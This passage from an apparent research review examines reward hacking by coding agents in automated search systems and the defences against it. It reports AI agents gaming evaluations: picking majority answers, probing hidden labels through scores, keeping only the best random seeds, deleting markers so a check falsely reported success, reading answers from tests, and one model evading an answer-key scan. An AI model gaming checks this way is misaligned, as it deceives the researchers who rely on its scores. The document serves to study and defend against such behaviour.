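| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46.5 | 42.6 | 39.1 |

The held-out tasks may be harder, so the size of the drop doesn't show how much the runs overfitted. But Kimi's version scored highest on the search tasks and lowest on the held-out ones. Kimi was the only one of the three models to submit its top-scoring version, whose score is the most likely to be inflated by luck. This evidence of overfitting is weak, since each model had only one run and scores for identical code differed by up to 2.2 points.

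A held-out set doesn't catch every shortcut. Akhbari describes cases from the Automated Alignment Researcher, in which nine agents looked for ways to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. Agents found they could score well in mathematics by picking the most frequent answer, and in coding by grouping solutions by the language model that had written them. These shortcuts also worked on the held-out items, because those items had the same patterns.

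A program that picks the most common answer is clearly not a better way to train a model, even if every score improves. This is the strongest case for having a person or a judge read the method. Testing on data from a different source could also expose the shortcut, if that data lacks the pattern the shortcut relies on.

Some agents in that project also recovered hidden labels by submitting both possible labels for a held-out item and keeping the one that scored higher. A test set is no longer held out once the search can use its scores this way, so the researchers should withhold the scores until the search ends. Other agents ran a method with many random seeds and shared only the best result. An evaluator can prevent this by choosing the seeds itself.

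### Access to the scoring code

An agent with access to the scoring system can cheat without finding a flaw in it. In 2025, the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own code, removed the markers that a check used to detect made-up tool use, so the check wrongly reported success. In the Automated Alignment Researcher, some agents got the answers to coding tasks by running the tests directly instead of using the models they were supposed to train.

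Making scoring code read-only stops agents from editing it, though they may still compromise the evaluation in other ways. The verse-recognition agents couldn't edit their scoring script, but some looked at other runs through shared version history or left notes in persistent memory for "future runs". This didn't alter the score, but the runs were no longer independent.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) tested a screening agent in a system called Vesper. Vesper gives each coding agent its own copy of a repository containing both the algorithm and the evaluation code. After the evaluator scores a program, the screening agent inspects it and excludes it as a parent for later programs if it appears to exploit the evaluation.

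The task was again circle packing. Without screening, the highest score exceeded ten billion, although the true maximum is below 2.88. The 26 circles' total area can't exceed 1, and for a given total area the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are the same size, so the sum can't exceed √(26/π). The paper doesn't separate programs that altered the evaluation code from those that exploited a flaw in it.

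The researchers removed all scores above 3 from the runs without screening afterwards. The table shows the best remaining score from two runs under each condition. In some conditions, the agents could also query a database of earlier attempts.

| Coding model | Database | Programs flagged | Best with screening | Best without screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
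| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

Ishibashi and colleagues write that screening improved the stronger model's results. But their figures show that screened and unscreened runs tied without the database, and that screened runs scored lower with it. Screening looks beneficial only if one compares valid scores with the impossible ones that unscreened runs recorded.

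Screening also used part of a fixed token budget, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs. The researchers attribute the weaker model's lower scores to producing fewer programs too, but that model produced only 3% to 8% fewer. With two runs per condition, chance could account for much of the difference.

Screening could still be useful despite this experiment's results. On this task, a rule that rejects scores above 2.88 would easily catch the obvious cheats. But it would miss a cheat that scored 2.7, and many research problems have no known maximum. The screening agent's accuracy is also unknown because the paper doesn't report how many flagged programs a person confirmed as hacks.

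The paper concludes that more capable models produce more hacks, but it compares only two models in Vesper. GPT-5.2-Codex also ran in OpenEvolve, where it wrote programs without tools or access to files. Its highest score there was 2.54, with no impossible values. Vesper and OpenEvolve differ in several ways, but this result suggests that access to tools and files may affect hacking as much as model capability does.

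Huang and colleagues instead limit what the model can access. In Evo-Bench, it can write only to the harness it is improving and to a scratch area. The harness then runs from a read-only copy in a separate sandbox that doesn't contain the answers or the scoring code, and scoring happens outside that sandbox. This directly blocks changes to the scoring code, but the size of its effect is unknown because the researchers didn't repeat any runs without the protections.

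Isolation couldn't stop agents from looking up answers, because some tasks require web access. Evo-Bench therefore scans retrieved text for known answer keys and gives zero to any attempt that obtained one. One of the nine models, MiniMax M3, evaded the scan. Codex audited the full logs and identified the affected attempts, and the researchers set those scores to zero as well. The corrected total was 41.4, which put MiniMax M3 fifth. Evo-Bench doesn't report the original total, so it is unknown how much the evasion raised the score.

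A quality component is a poor defence against tampering, since an agent that can change one score may be able to change the others. A held-out check works only if it uses scoring code the agent couldn't access.

### Few searches test the quality component itself

Most of these failures come from searches that measured only performance. Of the ten research systems in Akhbari's comparison, six optimise a single number, and only AlphaEvolve's evaluator is listed as multi-objective. The circle-packing evaluator measured one quantity, and the KV-cache score combined two samples from the same benchmark. The verse and probe searches used composite scores, but every component measured a type of error.

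None of the studies repeated a failed search with a quality component added, so the programs themselves are the main evidence on whether one would have caught these failures. Zhang and colleagues' consensus ranking did demote a program with a doubtful score, but it combined many measures of performance and none of simplicity. The verse-recognition task would suit a direct test because each run takes at most an hour. Researchers could repeat the first study with a judge's grade for general, readable code added to the score, then count the memorised answers and test the programs on held-out recordings.
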